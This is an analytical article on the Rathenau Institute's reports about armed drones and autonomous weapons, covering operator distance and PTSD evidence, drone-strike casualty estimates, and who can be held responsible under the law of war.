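# The Rathenau Institute on armed drones and the autonomy of military robots

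## The Rathenau Institute and its reports on military robots

The Rathenau Institute (Rathenau Instituut in Dutch) is a research organisation in The Hague that studies the science system and the effects of new technology on society. It also supports public debate and political judgement, according to its *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* (2012), a four-page message to politicians and policymakers. Between 2010 and 2019 its researchers wrote repeatedly about remotely piloted armed drones and about autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a person. In most of this work, they treated drones as a first step towards autonomous weapons and so looked to them for early signs of trouble.

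The Rathenau Institute does technology assessment, which means studying a technology while people can still steer it and taking the findings to decision-makers. *Maatregelen voor cybervrede* (2019), the institute's message to the Dutch parliament, explains why this work should start early. Once a technology is in use, it becomes harder to control.

For robots the procedure had three steps, which *A Literature Review on New Robotics* (Royakkers and van Est, 2015) presents as questions: what robots can do now and will probably do in the medium and long term, what ethical questions follow, and which of those questions belong on the agenda of politicians and the public. Each answer depends on the one before, so a bad forecast can direct the ethical discussion at the wrong problem. The researchers relied mostly on other people's evidence. They read widely and interviewed some practitioners, but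 they ran no experiments with weapons, and the drone operators they quote had talked to American writers rather than to them.

### The publications

Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote most of the institute's work on weapons. Royakkers, who studied mathematics, philosophy and law, teaches ethics and technology at Eindhoven University of Technology. Van Est, who trained in physics and political science, coordinates research at the institute. In 2010 they published an academic article on the "cubicle warrior", the American defence expert Peter Singer's term for a soldier who fights through a screen far from the battlefield. They asked whether such a soldier can fairly be held responsible for the deaths he causes.

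Two years later, with Floortje Daemen, they widened the subject to robots in general. The Rathenau Instituut's *Overal robots* (2012), "Robots everywhere", is a Dutch book of about 260 pages on robots in the home, care, traffic, the police and the armed forces. The four-page message of the same year summarised the book for politicians. It recommended that they decide which tasks to give to robots, seriously consider compulsory driver-assistance systems in cars, think early about care robots, and work for an international ban on autonomous armed robots.

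The 2015 review covered the same five fields in Europe and the United States for an international academic readership. It also included newer events, such as the first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014. Royakkers and van Est's English book, *Just Ordinary Robots*, followed. In the foreword, Frans Brom, then the institute's head of technology assessment, calls it an "updated and drastically revised" version of the Dutch book. The military chapter, whose Dutch title was a question about whether the military robot was suitable or unsuitable, became "Armed Military Drones: The Ethics behind Various Degrees of Autonomy" in English.

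In 2012 the researchers expected armed ground robots on the battlefield in the short term, but in 2015 they wrote that they no longer did. Because of revisions like this, it is unsafe to quote one document as evidence of what another says. The definitions and arguments here come from the 2012 book and the 2015 review, and the English book may differ from both.

The later texts are short and written for particular meetings. The Tweede Kamer's *Toestemming deelname rondetafelgesprek over drones en killer robots* (2018) is a letter from the foreign affairs committee of the Dutch lower house, which was planning a public round table on "drones and killer robots" for 21 January 2019. The committee wanted to hear, among others, the chief public prosecutor for aviation, so its interest evidently extended beyond military use. The institute's discussion note for the round table covered the challenges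 of regulating both technologies. The cabinet told parliament that it followed the discussion "with great interest", in a letter included in the papers of the Tweede Kamer (2019).

In September 2019, ahead of a committee debate on new weapons, the institute sent parliament *Maatregelen voor cybervrede* ("Measures for cyber peace"). It covers drones, autonomous weapons and cyberweapons under separate headings, and the institute no longer used drones to introduce the subject of autonomous weapons. Under drones, the institute mostly discusses whether the fire brigade, the police or the army should respond when a small one flies illegally over a city. Under autonomous weapons, it asks what is meant by "meaningful human control", the still disputed standard that people must keep real control over the use of force. Its example of doubtful control still resembles a drone operator, a person who decides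 on the basis of information that complex systems have gathered, filtered and interpreted.

### Why the researchers began with drones

In 2012, tele-operated drones were already killing people. These are unmanned aircraft that a person controls from a distance and that fire only when a person decides. American crews in Nevada flew the Predator over Afghanistan and launched its Hellfire missiles remotely. According to 2010 figures cited in *Overal robots*, the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, had flown more than a million hours and 80,000 missions since 2006, 85 percent of them combat missions. From 2009, the US Air Force trained more people to fly these aircraft than to fly fighters and bombers. Researchers could therefore use real cases to study how distance affects the decision to kill, but they had no such cases for robots that decide for themselves.

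The Dutch defence ministry had revived a project, stopped in 2007, to buy four unmanned observation aircraft for 100 to 250 million euros. They were to fly unarmed for the time being. Hans Hillen, the defence minister, did not rule out armed ones later, and argued that one has to know how a system attacks in order to defend against it. The researchers inferred from the ministry's papers that it would probably choose the Reaper, although much cheaper reconnaissance aircraft met its requirements. They attributed this to a letter to parliament, which said that the aircraft had to be easy to arm if the ministry later wanted to do so.

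In November 2011, during the debate on the defence budget, Marcial Hernandez introduced a motion asking the government to follow the principle "robots, tenzij" ("robots, unless") in every purchase of equipment. The armed forces would buy robots unless they had a reason not to. Hernandez was a former army officer who sat in parliament for the PVV, Geert Wilders's right-wing party. Hillen replied that existing policy already supported the principle and that more robots would be welcome, but that there was no money for them.

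*Overal robots* includes an interview with Hernandez that shows the disagreement more clearly than the motion does. He hoped robots would preserve the forces' striking power through heavy budget cuts. He thought a person should always keep final responsibility, certainly with the technology of the time, though he could imagine an exception for places where nobody should be, such as the waters around an oil platform off Nigeria. He differed from the institute mainly in that he wanted to buy the systems before discussing the ethics of their use, while Royakkers, Daemen and van Est wanted the ethics thought through before anyone deployed an armed robot.

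Hernandez was right that a debate held before any use has to rely on forecasts. For the four Dutch aircraft, however, the institute's order of debate before use seems better. Once a parliament has paid for an aircraft designed to carry missiles, it will find adding them a cheap and rather small step.

The researchers also complained that the ministry's own documents, and most of the American ones, hardly touched on social and ethical questions. They suspected that developers feared such questions would slow them down, but the book offers no evidence for this. They recognized that Dutch influence was limited, since the Netherlands was buying military robots off the shelf and would play no notable part in developing them. Its politicians could decide little more than what to buy, whether to arm it and what to argue for abroad.

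### Unarmed robots yes, armed robots not yet

*Overal robots* supports "robots, unless" for military robots that carry no weapons. These robots do work that soldiers call dull, dangerous and dirty, such as scouting routes, guarding camps and looking for roadside bombs. Roadside bombs had caused 40 percent of American military deaths, according to a 2008 count, and by the end of that year 12,000 ground robots were at work in Iraq, mostly making such bombs harmless. Developers were also working on vehicles that could reach a wounded soldier and put on an oxygen mask. Medics often cannot reach the wounded within the first half hour, when 90 percent of the deaths occur. The institute's researchers saw few objections to unarmed robots, one being the privacy of civilians. They suggested that the billions meant for the F-35, the crewed fighter the Netherlands planned to buy, would be better spent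 on unmanned systems.

The distinction between unarmed and armed machines is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to how much a machine contributes to a death. The same chapter notes that small reconnaissance aircraft can search for targets and pass on their positions for conventional bombing, so an aircraft without weapons can still take part in an attack. The distinction is reasonable for a study of who decides to kill, because it separates machines that fire from those that don't.

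The researchers asked whether armed robots conflict with the law of war, who is responsible when one causes unlawful harm, and whether the spread of these robots to other states and to terrorists poses an irresponsible danger. They wrote that the answers often depend on how autonomous the robot is, so they needed definitions.

### What counts as a military robot

*Overal robots* defines a military robot as a reusable unmanned system for military purposes with some form of autonomy. It can be mobile or stationary. A machine under complete remote control, like a toy car, does not qualify because it has no autonomy. The Predator counts as a military robot because it carries out some activities by itself based on its sensors, while a person stays in command and decides whether to fire.

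The word "reusable" excludes torpedoes, ballistic missiles, smart bombs and mines. It would also exclude a flying bomb that circles over an area, picks out a target and destroys itself in the attack, no matter how little a person had to do with the choice. This is awkward for a study of autonomy, because whether a weapon survives its attack has no bearing on who selected the target.

Within the definition the book distinguishes three types of armed robot.

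- A tele-operated armed robot leaves the decision to destroy a target to a person. The Predator is one. So is SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007.
- An autonomous armed robot selects and attacks targets without a person. It follows a fixed program, so that people can predict its actions and trace them afterwards. The book's description of the SGR-A1 fits: a South Korean sentry gun for the border with North Korea that can detect intruders within 500 metres and shoot them without human intervention.
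- A self-learning armed robot has no explicit program for its task. It builds a model of the task from examples and applies the model to new cases, as a machine might if it had worked out from thousands of pictures what an enemy soldier looks like. Its actions, on the book's account, can be neither predicted nor traced. No such weapon existed in 2012, and the researchers thought it was still some decades away.

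By these definitions, the Dutch navy already had an autonomous weapon. Its frigates carried the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that detects an incoming missile, calculates its path, aims and shoots it down. Firing at missiles over open sea raises few of the questions that firing at people does, but the example shows that the term "autonomous" applies to a wide range of weapons.

The division into three types also mixes up who decides with how the software was developed, which are separate matters. An operator who decides on every shot may be looking at a screen on which machine-learning software has marked the targets. Even a fixed program may behave unpredictably, because whole teams write the software for an armed robot and no single programmer knows all of it, a point the researchers themselves make when they discuss product safety.

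### Where the person stands, and what the law asks

A second set of terms describes the person's position. Someone who makes each decision to attack is "in the loop", like the operator who fires a Predator's missile. Someone who supervises a machine that makes the decision is "on the loop", like an officer who watches a ship's gun engage incoming missiles and can switch it off. If the gun fires with nobody watching, people are "out of the loop". The gun in this example is the same whether people are on the loop or out of it, so a navy could move its people out of the loop without buying anything new.

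The institute sees these positions as a sequence. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had described a shift from in, to on, to out of the loop, and both *Overal robots* and the 2015 review use his phrase to describe an observed trend. This trend is the more fundamental reason for beginning with drones. If operators gradually move from deciding to supervising, autonomy can develop through the tele-operated drone without anyone having decided to introduce it.

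The law of war is the standard for judging all of these weapons. One part governs when a state may use force, and another governs how the parties may fight. Two rules from the second part recur throughout the institute's work.

Discrimination means attacking only military targets, which exclude hospitals and soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded. Seeing a target clearly is not always enough to apply the rule. The researchers mention tribesmen in Afghanistan who carry a weapon by custom and are hard to tell from armed insurgents.

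Proportionality allows an attack on a military target to harm civilians only if the harm is not excessive relative to the military gain. Flattening an inhabited block of flats to kill one sniper would break this rule, even though the sniper is a lawful target. Proportionality and discrimination therefore need separate tests. The engineer John Canning had proposed robots that attack only enemy weapons and never the people who hold them, which would seem to satisfy discrimination. *Overal robots* replies that destroying a weapon can still be disproportionate if civilians die in the attack.

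## Drones in use: operators' accounts and strike records

The institute's researchers drew two warnings from the drones already in service. Operators who kill through a screen may lose their grasp of what they are doing, and owners of a weapon that kills fewer bystanders per strike may be tempted to use it much more often. Both effects had supposedly begun, so interviews, surveys, medical records and counts of the dead can at least partly test the warnings.

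### The cubicle warrior argument

In their 2010 article, Royakkers and van Est begin their argument about operators with the odd position of a drone pilot in Nevada. Nobody can shoot back at him, so he has no reason to be afraid, but his cameras show him the war up close. He may see his own missile kill civilians, or watch a massacre he cannot stop. After a twelve-hour shift he drives home, and twenty minutes later he is at the dinner table asking his children about their homework. American journalists had reported that crews were exhausted and that the work caused tension in their families.

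If realistic images upset operators, the armed forces could show them less realistic ones, such as a dot in place of the enemy. Royakkers and van Est call this "photo shopping" the war, and they think it would be technically easy because the battlefield already reaches the operator as digital data. In the worst case they imagine, an operator believes he is shooting at characters in a computer game while he is killing real people on the other side of the world.

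Royakkers and van Est draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura to explain the effect of seeing people as dots. Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off the guilt that would normally keep them from doing harm, such as seeing their victims as less than human. An operator who sees dots feels less stress but also thinks less about the people he kills. The result is moral distance, a weakened sense of what his lethal act does to its victims. Royakkers and van Est conclude that he no longer fully knows what his decision means, so they doubt whether anyone can fairly blame him for it.

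They did not want operators to suffer for the sake of their conscience. They asked for screens that make the moral reality of an attack clear while also calming the strong emotions that can lead soldiers to commit war crimes. They admitted that such screens would be difficult to build.

The argument depends on the claim that operators' stress leads designers to show dots on the screen. There is little evidence for this, and the dots seem to be a prediction rather than something observed. The 2010 article proposes abstract images, while the Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book states that designers had already changed the interface because of the strain on operators. The book cites two magazine articles, from 2005 and 2006, which the 2010 article had cited only for the strain itself. By contrast, *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues,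 2014) describes American crews who use high-definition video to follow people, attack them and survey the damage afterwards.

The psychological evidence is also indirect. Royakkers and van Est cite two studies to show that moral disengagement leads to harmful behaviour, one on support for military attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia and the other on whether people would choose death for the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks. Both concern opinions about violence, and neither examined whether a certain kind of screen changes what a soldier does with a missile.

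### The operators' own words

The article and the book both show how little killing can mean to an operator by quoting a man who had expected it to be a "life-changing experience". He found that it was like squashing an ant, after which you might go and get some pizza. The article calls him a cubicle warrior, while the book calls him an operator. Both cite Singer's book *Wired for War*.

He was in fact an infantryman. In *Soldier's words haunting now*, written for the Washington Post in 2006, Tilghman recalls hearing these sentences that February from Steven Green, a 21-year-old private at a small base about 20 miles south of Baghdad. Where the Dutch researchers print an ellipsis, Green said that he had shot a man who would not stop at a traffic checkpoint. Whoever made the cut removed the detail that would have shown readers he was not talking about drones.

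Green's battalion was losing about one soldier a week. He had lain across a dying sergeant on the hood of a Humvee to keep him from falling off, and had heard him stop breathing. In November 2006 a federal grand jury indicted Green on charges including premeditated murder over the deaths of an Iraqi girl and members of her family, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Ft. Campbell Soldier Indicted in Iraqi Civilian Deaths* (2006).

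The ant remark is therefore not evidence that distance makes people indifferent. If anything, it counts slightly against the argument, which depends on a contrast between people who kill from far away and people who kill close by, because the most callous person quoted here was close by. Distance may still do harm, since we cannot infer how a pilot in Nevada feels from one soldier's indifference at a checkpoint.

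The researchers had other evidence that soldiers on the ground set a low standard for comparison. Their 2012 book cites an American survey of soldiers in Iraq in which fewer than half thought that civilians should be treated with respect, and 10 percent said they had mistreated some. Anger after the loss of a comrade doubled the mistreatment. Singer (2009) points out in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that drone pilots have less reason for such anger, because they do not watch their friends die around them, and that they can take their time. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch told Singer that Israeli drones in the 2006 Lebanon war could circle over a possible target for minutes or hours before anyone decided whether to strike, while a jet's crew had seconds.

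In the same essay, Singer also worries that distance will leave some soldiers "too calm, too unaffected by killing", and Royakkers and van Est repeat this in nearly the same words. Singer quotes an army chaplain who feared that soldiers would come to see the enemy as "blips on a screen". The chaplain was warning of a danger, not describing what Predator crews saw.

Two other remarks in the Dutch texts are better evidence. The remark about the dinner table comes from a Predator pilot in Nevada, according to Singer in a talk transcribed by Media Roots (2011). That pilot sounds troubled rather than indifferent. The 2010 article attributes the other remark, that the work is "like a video game" and can get "a little bloodthirsty", to a young man who flew drones over Iraq and Afghanistan. Singer quotes both pilots, and two are enough to show that such feelings exist, but not how common they are.

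Soldiers in other jobs also compared operating drones to playing games. When the Pentagon introduced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops nicknamed it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The Pentagon soon cancelled the medal.

### Surveys and medical records

In that talk Singer also said that drone pilots had higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than many of the units in Iraq. PTSD is a lasting condition that can follow a terrible event and involves intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. Surveys suggest a different picture, at least when drone crews are compared with soldiers in general. In 2010 Wayne Chappelle's team surveyed 670 members of Predator and Reaper crews, and 5 percent had symptom checklist scores that put them at high risk of PTSD.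 The figure was 2 percent among airmen at the same base who had no combat role, and 12 to 17 percent among soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan.

Chappelle and colleagues later repeated the survey with 1,094 crew members from 17 squadrons. They found that 1.57 percent reported severe PTSD symptoms and 10.72 percent had high general distress, down from about 20 percent in the first survey. In both surveys, the crews complained mostly about working conditions such as staff shortages, rotating shifts and long hours.

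The improvement is hard to interpret. In 2010 the researchers visited the units and handed out paper forms, whereas for the second survey commanders e-mailed a link to an anonymous web page. About 39 percent of crew members answered the first survey and 49 percent the second. If those in the worst condition avoided the questions, both sets of figures are too low.

The result also depends on how researchers define a case. Chappelle's team had used a total symptom score. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014) instead looked for the pattern of symptoms described in the psychiatric manual and found it in 4.3 percent of 1,084 Air Force drone operators. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) compares this figure with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment and with 1 percent in drone operators' medical records. Many operators with symptoms evidently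 never get a diagnosis.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber of the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center used medical records to compare drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to the Middle East. Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* reported that the two groups had mental health problems at the same rate. The comparison is useful because both groups are pilots, who differ from other soldiers in training and selection, but it leaves out the rest of the drone crew. In Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, drone pilots had a lower risk of mental disorders than airmen in other occupations, while the rest of the drone crew had a higher risk of PTSD than those airmen.

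The largest study, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), followed the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had worked as drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the others. The operators were younger on average, and more of them had never been in combat. After adjustment for such differences, the operators' risk was still 34 percent lower.

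Some of that gap may come from who was tested. Operators were 35 percent less likely to take a PTSD screening questionnaire, and among soldiers who did take it, Nelson and colleagues found no significant difference in adjusted scores. Many Army operators also only observe, flying scouting missions for ground troops, and the study does not compare them with operators who fired missiles.

Evidence from other countries is thin. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 percent of whom had seen battlefield scenes. The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level for a diagnosis, but the group was too small to show much about rare but serious cases.

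A recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026), is gloomier. Xue, Sun and colleagues, all from Chinese military hospitals, argue that drone operators suffer less from fear than from guilt, burnout and "moral injury", the distress of having violated one's own moral beliefs. They suspect that the PTSD diagnosis misses this because it was designed around threats to one's own life. This is plausible, but they are careless with numbers. They give the PTSD rate in the Army study as 8.2 percent, while Nelson and colleagues report 3.26 percent. They also say in one place that PTSD is as common among operators as among some combat troops, and in another that it is less common.

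The US Congress evidently considers the matter unsettled. Its defence policy act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to study people who fly or support drones in combat. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the study would cover PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury, and would include analysts as well as operators. Because these are all forms of distress, an operator who had killed many people and felt nothing about it would probably be assessed as healthy.

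The existing studies have the same limitation because they test whether drone crews suffer but do not test moral distance. A minority of crews seem to suffer, fewer than among soldiers back from the front. One would expect a low rate of PTSD if the job is less traumatic, but also if operators have stopped caring about the people on the screen.

### When the target becomes a person

In *Drones, information technology, and distance*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2013) accepts that distance can make killing easier. He begins with the crew that bombed Hiroshima, who saw the light and the cloud but none of the people. A fighter who can touch his opponent has to deal with a face and a body like his own. Weapons from the thrown stone onwards have gradually removed that obstacle, and the drone appears to complete the process.

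But a drone crew spends most of its time watching. It may see how a man lives and whom he meets, and begin to piece together a story about him. Coeckelbergh uses the term "empathic bridging" for the way the screen that separates the operator from the target also lets the operator see the target as a person with a face and a life. He relies on what pilots and commanders told the press, so his evidence is no broader than Singer's. Still, Chappelle and other Air Force researchers similarly write that operators can become attached to people they track, and can feel grief and remorse when a mission kills bystanders.

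This is a strong reply to the argument about dots because it separates how far away the operator is from how much he sees, which Royakkers and van Est tend to treat as one thing. A bomber pilot a few kilometres above a town may know much less about the people below than a drone pilot on another continent. If so, moral distance depends largely on the images and on how long someone looks at them. It could therefore grow again once operators mainly supervise software that monitors the images for them.

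Coeckelbergh writes that empathy does not generally stop operators from killing. An operator who has watched a man play with his children for a week and then fires at him knows what he is doing, so the problem is no longer that the screen deceives him.

Drone crews can feel both stress and indifference. Some people will be more affected than others, and a person may be worn out by night shifts without giving the targets much thought. Xue and colleagues also suggest that distance dulls empathy during an attack but deepens guilt later, when operators imagine the people they killed. They call for virtual reality experiments to test this theory.

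One cannot use the same figures as proof of both. According to the 2010 article, abstract images relieve stress by making operators less aware of what they do. The fall in distress between Chappelle's two surveys, which would ordinarily be good news, might then be bad news. It may also only reflect the change from paper forms to a website. An experiment could provide better evidence by giving trained crews the same simulated attack with detailed and with abstract images, and comparing how often they fire and what they remember about the people they hit.

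### Precision and the number of strikes

The Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book also warns, following Noel Sharkey, that drones might increase civilian deaths overall even though they can reduce them in a single attack. In the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft flew above 15,000 feet to keep their pilots safe, and from that height they bombed a convoy of refugee buses that they mistook for Serbian tanks. A drone can fly lower and watch for longer, which can reduce civilian deaths in an attack. But a commander who would not send a B-52 bomber after a few fighters in a village, because it would kill far too many civilians, may consider a drone attack proportionate. More targets then become acceptable, including some close to people's homes, and the total harm from many small attacks can exceed that from a few large ones.

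The book supports this with estimates by the New America Foundation, a US think tank, of American drone strikes in Pakistan. The rates below are calculated from those estimates.

| | 2004–2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 9 | 118 |
| People killed | about 100 | about 800 |
| Civilians killed | 9 | 46 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| Civilians killed per year | 2.25 | 46 |

The left-hand column covers four years and the right-hand column only one, so the increase is larger than it looks. Civilian deaths per strike fell by about 60 percent, but the number of strikes per year rose about fiftyfold, so civilian deaths per year rose about twentyfold. This is the pattern one would expect from Sharkey's argument.

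The estimates are unreliable, however. American officials treated the strikes as secret, so outsiders had to work largely from press reports, which often left unclear who was a civilian. According to a note in the book, Pakistani sources such as Pakistan Body Count claimed 50 civilian deaths for every militant killed. At that ratio, about 784 of the 800 people killed in 2010 would have been civilians, compared with New America's estimate of 46.

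A 2009 Pakistani newspaper report cited by Royakkers and van Est attributed 687 civilian deaths to 60 strikes, or more than 11 per strike. Its headline compared these deaths with those of 14 al-Qaeda men, again a ratio of about 50 to one, and had no category for Taliban fighters outside al-Qaeda. Some of the 687 may well have been fighters. New America's numbers, by contrast, could undercount civilians if the reports behind them counted unidentified dead men as militants.

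The early figures are especially sensitive to how the dead were classified because they cover only nine strikes. If 20 of the people whom New America did not count as civilians were in fact civilians, the early rate would be 3.2 civilian deaths per strike, and the yearly total would have risen about sixfold rather than twentyfold, assuming that the 2010 figure is right.

Even perfect counts would not show that precision caused the extra strikes. The Predator was already carrying guided Hellfire missiles before 2004, so its accuracy alone cannot explain the rise from about two strikes a year at first to 118 in 2010. The American Predator fleet had also grown from fewer than 10 in 2001 to some 180 in 2007, according to Singer, and a new president had taken office. Better intelligence could have produced more targets. The lack of risk to a pilot could also make a government readier to strike,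 even with an inaccurate drone.

The reason for the fall in deaths per strike is also unclear. By New America's figures, the average strike killed 11 people in the early years and 7 in 2010. Crews may have aimed better, or they may have attacked cars more often and houses less often, and the figures fit either explanation.

The book adds that civilian deaths reduce support for peace. It quotes Baitullah Mehsud, a Pakistani Taliban commander killed by an American drone in August 2009, who said that every civilian killed from the air brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. Mehsud had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

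Testing Sharkey's argument would require knowing what the Americans would have done without drones. Drones probably saved lives if the Americans would otherwise have bombed the same villages from crewed aircraft, but they increased the number of deaths, however accurate they were, if most of the targets would have been left alone. The evidence would be in the files of the people who chose the targets, especially records of attacks they first rejected as too dangerous for civilians and later approved because a drone could carry them out.

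## Who can be held responsible: the legal and moral arguments

Suppose a weapon kills a farmer walking home at dusk with a spade over his shoulder. His family wants to know who is to blame. The candidates are the manufacturer, the operator (if there was one) and the commander who decided to use the weapon.

Suppose the operator of a tele-operated drone mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle and fires on him. Investigators can ask what the operator saw, how long he watched and whether a careful person would have made the same mistake. They will also look at the drone's maker if the camera failed, and at the commander if he ordered the attack on poor information.

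An autonomous robot with a fixed program has no operator to question. If its software matches a farmer to a description of an armed man, engineers can trace how that happened, then ask who wrote the description and who sent the robot to a road that farmers use. If the Rathenau researchers are right that nobody can trace a self-learning robot's actions, this way of finding out who is responsible would not work for that kind of robot.

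### Sparrow's argument and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies must not use weapons for which nobody can be held responsible. The Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book adopts much of his reasoning. The law of war governs what people do to each other, so we can apply it only if we can identify the people responsible. The family of a dead civilian has a right to know what happened, who was responsible and why.

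Sparrow then finds no suitable person to hold responsible. A maker who warned the buyer about the weapon's limits has met his obligation, and the weapon's autonomy breaks the link between his programming and its later behaviour. Blaming the commander would be unfair because he did not control the weapon's decisions, and punishing the robot makes no sense.

Andreas Matthias had described the same difficulty in 2004 for learning machines in general and called it a responsibility gap. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, repeat his example of a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells from microscope images. A machine that learns can change its factory settings, so its maker no longer controls what it does.

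Sparrow's first step seems too strong. People have always died in war through hidden faults in shells and bombs, without anyone being culpable. Two committees that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs (AIV) and one on international law (CAVV), write in *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015) that an unforeseeable malfunction in an autonomous weapon does not differ fundamentally from one in any other weapon. The law requires attackers to take care and can allow for an occasional death for which no one is culpable, but hardly for a weapon that regularly causes such deaths, because its owner could then kill civilians without anyone being held responsible.

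### The South African gun

In October 2007 a South African army robotic gun malfunctioned and fired 500 explosive rounds, killing nine of the army's soldiers and wounding fourteen. Royakkers, Daemen and van Est use this accident in the Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book to disagree with Sparrow. Sparrow thought nobody could reasonably be blamed for an unforeseeable defect, and that designers were responsible only if they had been negligent and had told the buyer too little about the risks.

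The Dutch researchers reply that designers have a duty to make a weapon safe, even if they warn the buyer. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which those who introduce a technology must make a plausible case that its risks are acceptable. Usually, opponents have to prove that it is dangerous. For a gun, the principle means working out what happens when each part fails, duplicating the critical parts, and making the gun switch itself off when something breaks. The researchers also want international safety standards and a certificate, as for industrial robots. Product liability law is already a sufficient basis for holding makers to account if they have not taken reasonable care.

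They apply this rule to the South African accident only conditionally, saying the designers were morally responsible if they had not done everything reasonable to make the gun safe. The book does not establish whether the designers did, so the accident illustrates the rule but is not evidence that it works.

The gun case is also easier than the farmer's, because the dead soldiers belonged to the army that used the gun, while the farmer's family would probably have to sue a foreign state or company. The AIV/CAVV list the obstacles: finding a court with jurisdiction, getting past a state's immunity, and enforcing a judgment abroad. Royakkers and Olsthoorn add that designers of military equipment rarely answer for accidents caused by poor design. By 2018 they called product liability inadequate for lethal malfunctions, so Royakkers had evidently lost some confidence in it.

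A duty of care also covers only what a careful maker could foresee. The 2012 researchers therefore agree with Sparrow about self-learning weapons. Because the designers cannot foresee what such a weapon will do, and nobody else can fairly be blamed for it, the researchers conclude that an army cannot use it without breaking the law of war.

### The missing commander

The 2012 researchers say that the commanding officer and the defence ministry could be held responsible, but then discuss only designers and manufacturers. This is a serious omission, because someone still has to decide to send a weapon to war, even if it chooses its own targets.

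The AIV/CAVV based their 2015 answer on a distinction between the narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, and a "wider loop", in which people set the goal, choose the weapon and weigh the danger to civilians. A person can be out of the narrow loop and still make the decisive choice in the wider one. The commander who decided to use the weapon is then responsible, and possibly also the soldier who activated it. If the commander could not be reasonably sure that the weapon would distinguish farmers from fighters, he should not have used it.

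Under Dutch criminal law, it is enough that a commander knowingly accepted a considerable chance of a war crime. The International Criminal Court probably requires more, which could leave a gap in responsibility. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their soldiers' crimes, but prosecutors cannot treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, because nobody can punish a machine, so the commander has to answer for his own decision to use it.

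Royakkers and Olsthoorn extend this to learning robots, a clear change from 2012. They point out that a robot's original programming still limits what it can learn to do. They also cite Champagne and Tonkens, who propose that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does, and that the army not deploy the robot if no officer is willing.

A signature does not give the officer more control over the weapon, so Sparrow could still call the blame unfair. But an officer who sends a weapon he cannot predict into a place full of civilians has done something wrong before it fires. The difficult case, a weapon that passed realistic tests and then did something nobody expected, looks much like an ordinary hidden defect.

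In 2015 the Dutch committees expected a real gap in responsibility only with weapons that adapt themselves and attack targets nobody had foreseen. They thought such weapons were decades away. The AIV/CAVV's update of that advice, *Autonome wapensystemen* (2021), concedes that possibly no individual will be legally liable for the harm an autonomous system does, because each person performed a limited task properly. The committees suggest making the state pay for damage from technical failures whether or not it was at fault, which would need a new treaty.

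Payment would help the farmer's family and give the state a reason to buy weapons carefully, but the family would still not know why he died. They can find out only if the weapon keeps records. Philip Alston, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom the AIV/CAVV cite, observed that existing unmanned weapons stored no data that could be used to investigate a death. A family could therefore be left without an explanation even when a person was operating the drone remotely.

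### The case for armed robots

Some writers think armies may be obliged to use armed robots. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk (2010), as the Rathenau Instituut's book presents it, makes it wrong to order a soldier to risk death if a robot could do the job. A soldier searching a house has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in front of him is a fighter, whereas a robot can wait until somebody shoots at it, because the army loses only a machine if it waits too long.

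Protecting soldiers is a good argument for tele-operated robots, provided that the robots do the job as well as soldiers do. It gives little reason to make them autonomous, because the operator is already out of danger and taking the decision away from him would not protect any more soldiers.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for autonomy. Robots feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge and need not protect themselves, so he expects them to obey the law of war better than soldiers under stress. He wants to build the law and the rules of a mission into an "ethical governor", software that restrains the weapon. At first it would assist people by suggesting ammunition, estimating the damage and blocking attacks that seemed likely to harm too many civilians. A commander could override it, but a court could hold it against him that he had been warned.

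The evidence about stressed soldiers comes from a 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq, which is also the source of the earlier figures on mistreatment of civilians. According to the 2012 book, a third of the soldiers thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life, fewer than half would report a colleague for unethical behaviour, and 12 percent thought Iraqi civilians could be regarded as insurgents.

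These answers show that soldiers are far from perfect, and since people tend to hide their own misconduct, the true figures may be worse. But the survey did not compare soldiers with robots or show that stress explains most of the answers. Approval of torture can be a settled opinion, and an officer who holds it may help write the robot's rules. Soldiers' reluctance to report colleagues supports Arkin's more modest idea of a robot that records violations, which would not need to be armed.

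Royakkers, Daemen and van Est respond to Arkin mainly on discrimination, the requirement to distinguish legitimate targets from other people. Sensors can detect a human being, but not whether that person is a fighter, is badly wounded or intends to surrender. Judging this requires understanding people's intentions and the situation, especially where insurgents wear no uniform. Proportionality is no easier to judge, because no algorithm could weigh civilian harm against military gain. The researchers conclude that robots without such understanding will certainly not make better ethical decisions than people.

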